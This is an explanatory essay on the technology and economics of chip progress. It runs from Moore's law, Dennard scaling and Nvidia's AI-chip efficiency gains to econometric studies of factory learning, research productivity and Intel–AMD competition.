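cost per transistor = (wafer cost per unit of area) ÷ (working transistors per unit of area)

Chip size drops out of this equation, because a larger chip holds more transistors but also uses more silicon.

Suppose a new process node doubles the number of transistors per unit of area. If a wafer costs 30% more to process, each transistor costs 1.3 ÷ 2 = 0.65 times as much as before, a fall of 35%. If a wafer costs 80% more, each transistor costs 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.9 times as much, a fall of 10%. If defects also reduce the share of working chips from 80% on the old node to 70% on the new one, each transistor costs about 3% more than before.

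Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, multiplied cost by the seller's markup to get price. He used the resulting equation to examine why the price of DRAM fell 64% a year between late 1995 and late 1998. Bits per unit of area grew by about 37% a year from 1996 to 1999, compared with 42% from 1976 to 1994, which is evidence against the popular explanation that chipmakers had started to introduce new nodes more often. Unless his data missed the most advanced manufacturers, which Flamm thought possible, the extra price decline must have come from something other than density.

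Transistor counts understate how much processors have improved. Flamm calculated from price indexes that the quality of microprocessors rose 142% a year from 1991 to 1999. A doubling of transistors every 18 months, the popular version of Moore's law, works out to only 59% a year. He attributed most of the difference to innovation beyond adding transistors.

The cost of processing a wafer has risen for decades. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that a typical piece of factory equipment cost about $12,000 in 1968 and expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The newer machines processed no more wafers per hour, but each wafer had 16 times the area, so equipment cost per unit of silicon rose about 60-fold before adjusting for inflation. Because many more transistors fit on the same area of silicon, Moore estimated that the cost of a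 transistor had still fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960.

It is harder to tell whether this has continued at the newest nodes. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's leading AI chips, doesn't publish its wafer prices, so figures for the cost of its transistors are outside estimates. Even for the mid-2000s, Intel has given two very different rates of decline for the cost of its own transistors. But we can calculate how much wafer prices would have to rise to cancel the gain in density. In a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that the spacing of a chip's metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold between the 28-nanometer node of 2012 and the 4-nanometer node of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. (Dally calls the numbers in the node names, which imply a sevenfold reduction, "a little bit made up".) If transistors shrank as much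 as the wires in both directions, almost nine times as many would fit in the same area, so a 4-nanometer wafer would have to cost almost nine times as much as a 28-nanometer wafer before its transistors became more expensive.

Memory and Nvidia's profit margin make up most of the purchase price of AI chips, so even a precise figure would give only part of the answer for them.

### How Moore's breakdown predicted a slowdown

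In 1975, Moore broke down the 65,000-fold growth in components per chip, which amounts to 16 doublings. Larger chips contributed just over four doublings, finer lines five, and cleverer design between six and seven. Larger chips did little to make each component cheaper, because only finer lines and cleverer design fit more components on the same area of silicon.

Moore expected the gains from cleverness to end because of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), memory chips that store data as packets of electric charge. In 1995 he recalled that he had forecast five more years of yearly doubling because he knew Intel was developing even larger CCD memories. Engineers then discovered that radioactive particles from a chip's packaging could erase stored data, and that CCDs were especially sensitive to them. The new memories never reached the market and, by his account, growth slowed at once.

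At their earlier rates, larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the number of components about every 1.7 years, which was close to the new pace. Moore found that over the next two decades lines kept getting finer at almost exactly their old rate, while chip size grew slightly more slowly than before. By splitting the trend into its sources, he had seen that one of them was nearly exhausted, which he could not have learned by extrapolating from his original chart.

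### Dennard scaling and its end

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink the type of transistor that most chips now use. Under their rules, engineers reduce the voltage in the same proportion as the transistor's dimensions. The power that a circuit uses when it switches is roughly:

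power = C × V² × f

C is the circuit's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is its voltage, and f is how often it switches. Suppose a new generation shrinks every length by a factor of 1.41. Capacitance and voltage fall by the same factor, and the circuit can switch 1.41 times as fast. Each circuit then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip does 2 × 1.41 = 2.8 times as much work with the same total power.

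Chipmakers didn't follow these rules exactly. According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), they kept the supply at 5 volts in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power density continued to rise even after they began to lower the voltage.

The voltage could not keep falling, because a transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch on. If engineers lower this minimum too far, current leaks through the transistor even when it is off, and making the transistor smaller doesn't solve the problem. Rambus, a chip company, says the industry generally agrees that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007.

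If the voltage stays fixed in the example above, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of 1.41, because only capacitance falls. Twice as many transistors still fit on the chip, but the same power budget allows only 1.41 times as much work instead of 2.8. The end of Dennard scaling therefore cut each new node's gain in performance per watt by two-thirds, from about 1.5 doublings to 0.5. Transistors could still get cheaper, but designers could no longer run them all at full speed without overheating the chip.

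### Nvidia's gain since 2012

Dally has published the best-known breakdown for AI chips. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compared Nvidia's K20X of 2012, which performed about 4 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which performs about 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 20,000 trillion. His 2026 lecture gave similar factors and also stopped at Blackwell, the generation before Rubin.

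| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Specialized instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process node | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Chip size | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product of the factors | 1,000× | | 4,800× | |

The shares are calculated from logarithms, so a factor of four counts twice as much as a factor of two.

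**Number formats.** The K20X used 32-bit numbers, while the H100 and B200 figures are for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the energy to about a quarter. In Dally's figures for an older 45-nanometer process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 16-bit one takes 1.1, and an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2.

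**Specialized instructions.** Before a GPU calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. This uses about 30 picojoules of energy, whereas a single multiplication and addition uses about 1.5. In 2017, Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices (grids of numbers). One tensor core instruction carries out 128 operations for 110 picojoules, plus the same overhead of 30. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so with tensor cores most of the energy goes into arithmetic.

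Dally credits the move from the 28-nanometer to the 4-nanometer process node with only a threefold gain in performance per watt. This is about what we would expect without Dennard scaling, because energy falls in proportion to length at a fixed voltage, and the wire spacing shrank almost threefold. Full Dennard scaling would have given a gain of up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times.

**Sparsity.** Many of the weights in a neural network (the numbers it learns in training) are close to zero and have little effect. Since 2020, Nvidia's data-center chips have been able to skip two out of every four weights if a developer sets them to zero, which doubles the peak speed. The developer usually then retrains the network so the remaining weights make up for the missing ones.

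**Chip size.** The B200 combines two pieces of silicon into one GPU. Each piece is as large as a lithography machine can print at once.

### How far to trust the shares

The split between number formats and design depends partly on how the gains are counted. The Next Platform, a computing news site, reported the same thousandfold gain but credited number formats with a factor of 4 and architecture with a factor of 100. Dally's figures for formats, instructions and sparsity also multiply to 400. For formats, Dally counts the energy used in multiplication, which falls 16-fold between 32 and 8 bits. The factor of 4 matches the gain in peak speed, which Del Sozzo and colleagues note usually only doubles each time the number of bits halves.

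Dally's factors also mix energy with speed. Excluding chip size, the factors for the B200 multiply to 2,400, but he reports that operations per joule improved only 1,250-fold. The B200 is 5,000 times as fast as the K20X partly because it uses about four times as much power. The factors are best read as rough estimates.

The share attributed to the process node is probably too low, since performance per watt doesn't capture the benefit of having more transistors. Tensor cores take up silicon, and smaller transistors let Nvidia fit far more of them on a chip. On a 28-nanometer process, Nvidia would have needed a much larger chip or fewer tensor cores. Staying at 28 nanometers would surely have reduced performance by more than a factor of three.

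Dally's breakdown is also for performance per chip, which has grown much faster than performance per dollar. Joining two pieces of silicon doubles performance but roughly doubles the silicon the manufacturer has to pay for. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of Nvidia's fastest data-center GPU rose about 23% a year from 2007 to 2025. At that rate, the price rises about 12-fold over 12 years, so a 5,000-fold gain per chip becomes about a 430-fold gain per dollar, before adjusting for inflation.

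Many users gain less than that. Someone who needs 16-bit numbers and can't use sparsity gets about an eighth of the B200's peak speed, which works out to a gain of about 54-fold per dollar over 12 years, or 39% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a trend for 16-bit performance per dollar directly and found almost the same rate without sparsity, 41% a year, and 50% with it.

### Gains that chipmakers can't repeat

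Moore's method of looking for exhausted sources of gains also applies to AI chips. Over the 12 years to the B200, peak performance per chip roughly doubled every year. It would have grown about 52% a year without the factor of 32 from number formats, and about 10% a year with only the factor of three that Dally attributes to the process node.

Nvidia has halved the length of the numbers its chips use three times, from 32 bits to 4, and only two more halvings would bring them to a single bit. Each halving reduces accuracy because it leaves fewer possible values. Going from 4 bits to 2, for example, cuts the number of values from 16 to four. An article in The Next Platform from before the H100 reported that Dally thought precision would not go much below 4 bits, because accuracy begins to suffer appreciably there.

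Even 4 bits required new techniques. Most weights are close to zero, with a few much larger ones. If a format covers the full range, many of its 16 values go to the rare, large weights, and the common small ones get rounded to the same few values. Engineers can instead cut off the extremes and space the 16 values more closely around the rest. Dally says that choosing the best cutoff makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. Nvidia's format also gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, which adds about another bit of accuracy. The scale factor takes 8 bits, so each number occupies 4.5 bits. With the same overhead, a 2-bit format would occupy 2.5 bits per number, so memory would hold 1.8 times as many numbers as it does with the 4-bit format, rather than twice as many.

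Dally has since become more optimistic. In his 2026 lecture he said formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits", and pointed out that data compression can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. However, a chip usually has to unpack compressed numbers before it multiplies them, so compression would help memory more than arithmetic. Dally acknowledged that going below 4 bits will be harder than going from 32 to 16.

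Specialized instructions can add even less from here. Overhead is down to about 11% in current GPUs, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by little more than a tenth. Sparsity could add more if networks worked well with fewer than two nonzero weights in every four, and chips could also skip zeros in the data passing through the network. In 2024, Dally expected sparsity, number formats and more efficient data movement to improve hardware efficiency another tenfold in total, but he gave no date. A tenfold gain is a little over three doublings, compared with about ten since 2012.

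None of these figures includes gains from software that makes better use of the same chip. In the 2026 lecture, Dally said that Nvidia's programmers made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on an industry benchmark within six months. Such gains reduce the cost of AI compute without changing a chip's peak speed, but they can't continue once the software comes close to that peak.

### Why memory bandwidth lags

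The changes that reduced the energy used for arithmetic had much less effect on the energy used to move data. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length in bits, so going from 32 to 4 bits cuts it by a factor of 8, compared with the factor of 32 that Dally gives for arithmetic. Tensor cores don't reduce the energy needed to fetch a number from outside the chip. Distance matters most, and in Dally's figures, reading 32 bits takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a large memory on the same chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. The last figure is about 170 times the energy of a 32-bit multiplication.

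Nvidia improved bandwidth in 2016 by moving its data-center GPUs to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and has a very wide connection to it. The best bandwidth more than doubled in one generation, from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. But HBM is expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its bandwidth grew about 14 percentage points a year faster than ordinary graphics memory's, but bandwidth per dollar grew at nearly the same slow rate for both. Over the whole period they studied, 16-bit performance per unit of bandwidth rose by about a third every year.

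The gap matters most when a language model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU must read all the weights from memory. A model with 100 billion weights at 4.5 bits each occupies about 56 gigabytes. The B200 reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs about 7 milliseconds per token. Each token also takes about 200 billion arithmetic operations, which the B200 could finish in 0.02 milliseconds at its peak speed without sparsity. With only one user, the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

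A provider can serve many users at once and use each weight for all of them when it arrives. In this example, it would take about 350 users to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, and more in practice, because the GPU also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation. Serving more users at once usually slows the answers for each of them. When reading a prompt, by contrast, the model can process all the tokens together. A new chip can therefore greatly reduce the cost of reading long documents but do much less for a single user who wants a fast reply.

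### What made engineers pursue these changes

A breakdown identifies the technical changes that raised performance, but it doesn't show whether they would have happened without growing sales. Number formats are the largest item in Dally's breakdown, and AI customers are an obvious reason for them. Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, which needed 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. It added faster 16-bit arithmetic after researchers had begun to train neural networks with 16-bit numbers. But the savings from shorter numbers follow from how multiplication works, and they were available to any chipmaker. AMD added its own matrix circuits in 2020, and Intel did in 2022. In 2017, AMD's best GPU was five times slower than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic, and by 2025 it was slightly faster. This could mean the advance was bound to come, or that all three companies wanted the same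 customers.

The history of 64-bit arithmetic is better evidence that demand matters. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's best GPUs peaked in 2022 and then fell, while their 16-bit performance kept rising. Nvidia had used its silicon for the shorter number formats that AI developers want. AMD's best GPU in 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic, so physical limits didn't cause the fall. Demand therefore influenced which calculations became cheaper. It may also have sped up progress overall, but we can't tell from this comparison, because Nvidia could have gained 16-bit performance simply by giving up 64-bit performance.

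The breakdown also leaves out the money spent to achieve these gains. Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years, and a table of technical factors can't show how much smaller the gains would have been with half as many engineers.

Even the timing of an invention can depend on production. Moore recalled that Fairchild Semiconductor, where he then worked, left the idea for the planar transistor untried for about two years because its engineers couldn't yet align four layers of patterns on silicon. They returned to it only after an older type of transistor had gone into production. It's unclear from his account whether they learned something they needed from production or simply had more time.

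Moore treated his breakdown as only a partial explanation. In 1995 he credited the industry's progress to a "fantastically elastic market" as well as to a technology in which smaller parts were better in almost every way. He noted that factory costs were rising much faster than revenue, and he increasingly thought that money would determine the pace of progress. If he was right, the steady contribution of finer lines in his breakdown reflected what chipmakers could afford as well as what was technically possible.

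## Econometric studies of the chip industry: factory learning, research spending and competition

If money sets the pace of progress in chips, as Moore came to think, its effects should be visible in chipmakers' sales, research budgets and prices. Economists have used these records to estimate how much factories learn from production, how much research Moore's law requires and how competition affects the industry. Chipmakers rarely publish their costs, so economists studying factory learning mostly infer costs from prices, using a theory of how firms set prices.

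### Learning to make one kind of memory chip

For years, the standard estimate was that a chip's cost falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative production. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) traced this figure to a 1983 US government report, which had taken it from a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The Commerce study compared average chip prices with total output from 1964 to 1975, using data from a bank's newsletter, and controlled for nothing else that might have lowered prices.

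Learning in a chip factory mostly means producing fewer defective chips. As many as 90% of the first chips of a new type may be defective, and with practice that share can drop below 10%. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, each working chip then costs about a ninth as much as it did at the start.

Irwin and Klenow had quarterly prices and each firm's shipments for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992, from chips that store about 4,000 bits (4K) to chips that store about 16 million (16M). The data cover 32 firms that sold memory on the open market. To estimate costs, they assumed that each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given what its rivals produce. The cost of making one more chip then follows from the price and the firm's market share:

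marginal cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ demand elasticity)

With their elasticity of 1.8, marginal cost is 44% of price for a monopolist and 90% for a firm with an 18% market share. The price of a new chip can therefore fall by half just because competitors arrive. Irwin and Klenow use the formula to separate this effect from learning.

They also allowed firms to learn from one another:

experience = own output + α × other firms' output in the same country + γ × output abroad

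The main estimates give an average learning rate of 20%, with α averaging 0.28 and γ 0.32. A firm gained about a third as much from a chip made by a competitor as from one of its own, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign competitors. But the rest of the industry had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so in total each firm gained at least as much from others' production as from its own. If these estimates are right, a surge of orders at one memory maker also lowers its competitors' costs.

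When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average learning rate barely changed, at 18%. The rates for the three newest generations changed much more, falling from 18% to 1% for 1M chips, rising from 19% to 32% for 4M chips, and falling from 16% to 7% for 16M chips. Experience and time rose together here too, so these three estimates are unreliable. Irwin and Klenow also mention a study by Gruber that found no significant learning for DRAM after controlling for time and current output.

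Inferring costs from prices can also go wrong when something other than competition moves the price. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had the same effect as a 25% rise in Japanese firms' costs for 64K and 256K chips. A researcher who didn't know about the agreement might have wrongly concluded that Japanese factories had become less efficient.

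### Why learning within a generation can't explain fifty years of progress

Irwin and Klenow estimated how much of this learning passes to the next generation of chip by including the previous generation's output in their measure of experience. A 4K chip counted 36% as much as a 16K chip toward experience in making 16K chips, and a 256K chip counted 13% toward 1M chips. The estimate for 64K chips was 31%, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the other four cases, the carry-over was practically zero. Consistent with this, seven firms with no experience of making earlier generations successfully entered the DRAM market with the 64K generation, while five others left.

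One likely reason is that each generation needs its own manufacturing process and photomasks, the stencils for printing circuits. Knowledge can also be lost within a generation. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the plant where they developed it. It also finds that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to reduce defects and costs, rather than automatically from high production volume.

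When little experience carries over from one generation of memory chips to the next, learning can contribute little to the long-run fall in cost per bit. Suppose each generation stores four times as many bits per chip as the last. Firms start each generation with the same cost per chip and no relevant experience, and each doubling of their cumulative output cuts that cost by 20%. If they make the same number of chips in every generation, the final cost per chip is always the same, so the final cost per bit falls by 75% per generation, as it would if firms learned nothing. If they instead make twice as many chips in each generation as in the last, they gain one extra doubling of experience, and the final cost per bit falls by 80%. On a logarithmic scale, learning accounts for about a seventh of that decline, and fitting more bits on each chip accounts for the rest.

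On the same assumptions, a tenfold increase in orders for one generation of chip would cut that chip's final cost by about half, but the next generation would start again at the old cost. A learning rate measured over one product's life is therefore a poor guide to how demand affects long-run progress.

However, the test may have missed some carry-over. Irwin and Klenow estimated each generation separately and allowed each firm its own cost level. If making one generation lowered all of a firm's costs for the next by the same percentage, the benefit would appear in that level instead of in the estimate of carry-over. Flamm cites evidence that successive generations of DRAM reached higher shares of working chips, which suggests that some knowledge lasted, though better equipment could also explain it. Sales of one generation can also help pay for research on the next, an effect that a measure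 of carry-over in manufacturing experience isn't designed to isolate.

### Contract chipmakers from 2004 to 2019

Nvidia and many other chip designers have no factories and pay contract manufacturers, called foundries, to make their chips. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) studied foundries in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, using 17,089 survey responses from foundry customers. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for companies without factories between 2004 and 2019, and the study excludes memory chips. Customers reported the country where they bought each wafer but not the foundry, so Goldberg and colleagues treat each country as a single firm. This is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so for countries with several large producers.

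Like Irwin and Klenow, they infer costs from prices and market shares. Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on which production they count as experience:

| Production counted as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own, with the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also the country's own, with other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
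| Also other countries', with the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

A technology here is a combination of wafer size and line width. The estimate rises so much because of latecomers' pricing. At the 90-nanometer node, for example, Chinese foundries entered at much lower prices than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had, then cut those prices only slowly. This slow decline means that Chinese foundries learned little if a country learns only from its own production, but if it also learns from others, the low starting price is itself a result of learning. Other latecomers show the same pattern.

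The figure of 22.3% is therefore reliable only if this explanation of why latecomers are cheap is correct. Goldberg and colleagues control for wages and for subsidies that stay constant over time, but they can't rule out that governments subsidize the early stage of production more heavily. A foundry that enters late can also buy better equipment. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of learning from other countries may include improvements in lithography machines and other supplies. Some of those improvements might have arrived even if the first foundries had produced less.

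In the paper's preferred estimate, a wafer made with another technology counts 18% as much as one made with the same technology, so some experience carries over. A foundry that had made 10 million wafers on older nodes would start a new node with the equivalent of 1.8 million wafers of experience. This would lower its initial cost, but it would have to make another 1.8 million wafers on the new node to double that experience.

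This result conflicts with Irwin and Klenow's, perhaps because foundries can reuse more of their knowledge than memory makers can. The methods also differ. Goldberg and colleagues assign each country a single general cost level across all technologies, so if a country's costs are unusually low for one technology, this can appear in their estimates as an effect of experience with others.

The learning rates of 20% for memory and 22% for foundries also measure different things. Irwin and Klenow's rate is for a working memory chip, so it includes the benefit of fewer defects. Goldberg and colleagues used prices per wafer, and customers bore part of the risk of defective chips, so their estimate leaves out some of what customers gained as the share of working chips rose.

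Expected demand can lower prices early if foundries know they will learn from production. A foundry may accept a smaller profit on a new node to win extra orders, because the experience will reduce its later costs. Goldberg and colleagues simulate a market in which foundries ignore this benefit and find that prices would typically be 9% higher in Taiwan and 2% higher in Japan. These figures depend on the same pricing model, and the data end before the AI boom, which gave foundries less reason to cut prices to attract orders.

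### How much more research Moore's law came to need

Most of the long-run gain comes from new generations of chips, which companies develop through research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as:

research productivity = yearly growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

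Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. They assumed that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a constant continuous rate of 35% a year, equivalent to doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

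The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in this period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. If research were the only cause of progress and firms had stopped increasing it, growth would have slowed gradually, and the number of transistors would have doubled a little under four times over the next ten years instead of five.

The size of the fall depends on which research counts. Chip companies also paid for lower power use, better circuit designs, and chips for cars and televisions, none of which a transistor count captures. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues tried weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. At Intel, this share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. With these weights, research productivity fell 8-fold, and with a broader measure it fell 26-fold. (For Intel alone it fell 347-fold,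 but this is mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.)

Patents are a rough guide to the purpose of research, but other improvements would have to be enormous to cancel the decline in research productivity. Even with the 8-fold figure, the yearly growth rate would have had to rise from 35% to 280% for productivity to stay constant. The peak speed of Nvidia's AI chips has roughly doubled every year since 2012, a continuous rate of about 69%, which is only twice the growth rate of transistor counts. A broader measure of output would therefore show a smaller decline, but still a large one.

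For ordinary processors, the decline looks worse when output is measured by computing power, a better measure than transistor counts. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that computing power is what users care about, and that it grew 52% a year until 2003, 23% a year until 2011 and only 9% a year from then until 2014. On this measure, the inflation-adjusted research cost of each doubling of computing power rose by about 18% a year. The estimate is crude because it uses unsmoothed yearly figures, and it excludes AI chips, which have improved much faster.

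Research teams may also duplicate each other's work. If so, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas, and part of the apparent decline comes from this duplication. If the flow of ideas grows with the number of researchers to the power of three-quarters, a value that Bloom and colleagues also tried, the 18-fold fall becomes about 9-fold.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring research productivity by doublings of chip density. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 is a far larger step than the first doubling, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. This is a fair objection to describing researchers as less productive. But buyers benefit from percentage improvements in price-performance, so the effort each doubling requires is still the right quantity for judging whether the industry can afford to continue.

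A more serious problem is that Bloom and colleagues assume that the research caused the progress. If transistor density had grown at a constant rate by itself, and chipmakers had spent a fixed share of their growing revenue on research that achieved nothing, research effort would still have risen and the calculation would have shown the same fall in productivity. Experience curves have the same problem. Bloom and colleagues' data rule out a constant number of researchers having produced steady exponential growth, since the number was never constant, but they can't show how much slower progress would have been with less research.

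A change in the growth of spending would be more informative. Soft Machines notes that the industry's research spending leveled off around 2000 and that computing power began to grow more slowly a few years later. We would expect this if research drives progress, but the heat limit on clock speeds arrived at about the same time and could also explain the slowdown.

### The cost of a new factory generation

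Companies also have to pay to put new research into production. *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2011) reports Intel's 2009 estimate that adopting the equipment for its 32-nanometer node would cost $7 billion. Few companies sell enough chips to justify such a cost. According to Soft Machines, only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries were still developing leading-edge processes at the 10-nanometer node, and GlobalFoundries dropped out at 7 nanometers.

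Higher spending on factories doesn't necessarily make chips more expensive. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing each square centimeter of silicon rose 5.5% a year from 1983 to 1998, before allowing for defects. Because the share of chips that worked rose too, he considers it safe to assume that the cost per area of good silicon stayed about the same. That share can't exceed 100%, so increases in it can't offset higher processing costs indefinitely.

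Foundries can reach the necessary scale by combining orders from many designers, so a company like Nvidia can use a leading-edge factory without ordering enough chips to fill it. Orders for one kind of chip can also help pay for equipment that makes others. Before the AI boom, for example, orders for phone chips could help justify a foundry's investment in a node that AI chips would later use.

Soft Machines predicted that investment would stop soon, because the next doubling of processing power seemed likely to cost over $100 billion in research, compared with Intel's research budget of $12 billion in 2015. That forecast was too pessimistic for AI chips, whose performance per dollar has kept rising quickly. One reason may be that AI developers were willing to pay a great deal for better chips, which raised the returns to improving them.

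### How prices fall when equipment improves by itself

In *Moore's Law and the Semiconductor Industry*, Aizcorbe and Kortum take progress in chipmaking equipment as given and work out how it affects prices. When a chipmaker builds a factory, it commits to the equipment available at that time, called a vintage. It can't recover this money by selling the equipment later. Newer vintages make better chips, so the price of the old chip has to fall at the same rate as equipment improves:

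price = introduction price × e^(−g × age)

Here g is the continuous rate of progress in equipment. A chip's introduction price has to be high enough to pay for the equipment before the chip becomes obsolete. The model predicts that if equipment improves faster, prices fall faster, chips leave the market sooner and, more surprisingly, new chips cost more when they first go on sale.

Aizcorbe and Kortum tested these predictions on Intel's processors, treating Intel as a monopolist. They assumed a running cost of $75 per chip and an equipment cost of $486 for each chip of yearly capacity. To represent the faster progress after 1995, they raised g from 0.24 to 0.58. In the model, a chip's time on the market then drops from 3.8 to 2.1 years and its introduction price rises from $775 to $1,071. As predicted, Intel's chips left the market sooner and their prices fell faster, but their introduction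 prices fell slightly. The model's exit price of about $325 is also too high, since Intel's chips usually left the market at $100 to $150.

The model also implies that prices temporarily stop falling just after progress speeds up. Chipmakers expect new equipment to lose its value faster, so they stop investing until it is good enough to earn back its cost. With the numbers above, prices would stay flat for about seven months, then fall at the new rate. A pause in falling prices therefore does not always mean that technology has slowed.

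In Aizcorbe and Kortum's model, the assumption that matters for the debate about demand is that equipment quality depends only on the date, as in the time-trend model. When demand rises, chipmakers in the model build more capacity, but performance per dollar improves no faster. This result follows from the assumption rather than from the data.

### Why processors sped up in the 1990s and slowed after 2000

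Pillai used a similar model to explain changes in the pace of progress. He collected data on Intel and AMD processors from 1971 to 2008 and found that the growth rate of performance almost doubled in the 1990s, then fell by more than half after 2000. The model relates performance to the number of transistors, T, and their length, ℓ:

performance = T^α ÷ ℓ

The formula divides by ℓ because smaller transistors switch faster. The exponent α measures how well designers turn extra transistors into extra performance. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, so in the model the most profitable choice is to keep the chip the same size. The number of transistors therefore grows in proportion to 1 ÷ ℓ². If α is 0.5, halving ℓ doubles performance through faster switching and doubles it again because the chip has four times as many transistors.

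Intel adopted a new generation of equipment every 4.35 years on average before 1990, and about every two years in the 1990s. Each generation shrank transistors by about the same factor, so Pillai credits equipment makers with the acceleration. Intel kept adopting new equipment about every two years after 2000, so Pillai concludes that the slowdown came from processor makers, who were getting less performance from each improvement in equipment.

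The timing is good evidence that equipment contributed to the acceleration. The explanation of the slowdown is weaker, because the model assumes that halving a transistor's length always doubles its speed. That stopped being true when Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s. The model has no separate term for this change, so the missing speed gains appear as a lower α, as if designers had become less skilled.

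Pillai's financial evidence has a similar problem. In the 1990s, Intel's revenue rose by 0.97% for each 1% reduction in transistor length, but after 2000 it rose by only 0.26%. In the model, the percentage rise in revenue for each 1% reduction equals (1 + 2α) × (demand elasticity − 1). For a fall in α alone to explain the change, α would have had to be at least 1.3 in the 1990s, which means that doubling the number of transistors would have multiplied performance by about 2.5. That is implausible, because extra transistors usually bring diminishing returns, so demand for processors had probably changed as well.

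Sales have a limited effect in this model too. A larger market makes it worthwhile for Intel to adopt new equipment sooner, but it doesn't change the long-run pace of progress, because the rate at which equipment makers innovate doesn't depend on their sales.

### Did AMD make Intel innovate more?

AMD was Intel's only major competitor in processors, and Intel held 75% to 90% of the market during the years Pillai studied. According to Pillai, a 2009 paper by the economists Goettler and Gordon concluded that there would be more innovation if Intel were a monopolist than if it competed with AMD.

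Intel could plausibly have innovated faster without AMD. Because processors last for years, even a monopolist has to compete with the chips its customers already own, and it can sell them new ones only if these are clearly better. Without a rival, it also keeps all the profit from an improvement. But faster innovation need not make computing cheaper, since a monopolist can charge more for each new chip. The finding also depends on a model of what Intel would have done without AMD, as AMD never left the market.

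If the result applies to AI chips, Nvidia's high profit margins would not necessarily slow technical progress, even though they raise purchase prices. But the comparison is loose, because Nvidia's largest customers can design their own chips and have the same foundries make them, which most buyers of Intel's processors could not do.

### Which causal links these studies identify

| Possible causal link | How the studies treat it |
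|---|---|
| Making more of a chip lowers its cost | Irwin and Klenow and Goldberg and colleagues estimate this effect, using costs inferred from prices |
| Making one generation lowers the cost of the next | Irwin and Klenow find little effect, and Goldberg and colleagues find some |
| More research makes chips denser | Bloom and colleagues assume this and measure how much research accompanied each doubling |
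| Better equipment makes processors faster | Pillai builds this into a model and finds support in the timing of the 1990s acceleration |
| Higher chip sales speed up progress in equipment | Aizcorbe and Kortum and Pillai assume there is no effect |
| Competition increases innovation | Goettler and Gordon find the opposite, using a model of Intel and AMD |

The evidence is strongest for learning during the production of a single chip, but this learning has the least influence on the long-run trend. The evidence is weakest for the effect of chip sales on progress in chipmaking equipment. If higher sales lead equipment makers to do more research, demand affects the trend that the vintage models take as given.

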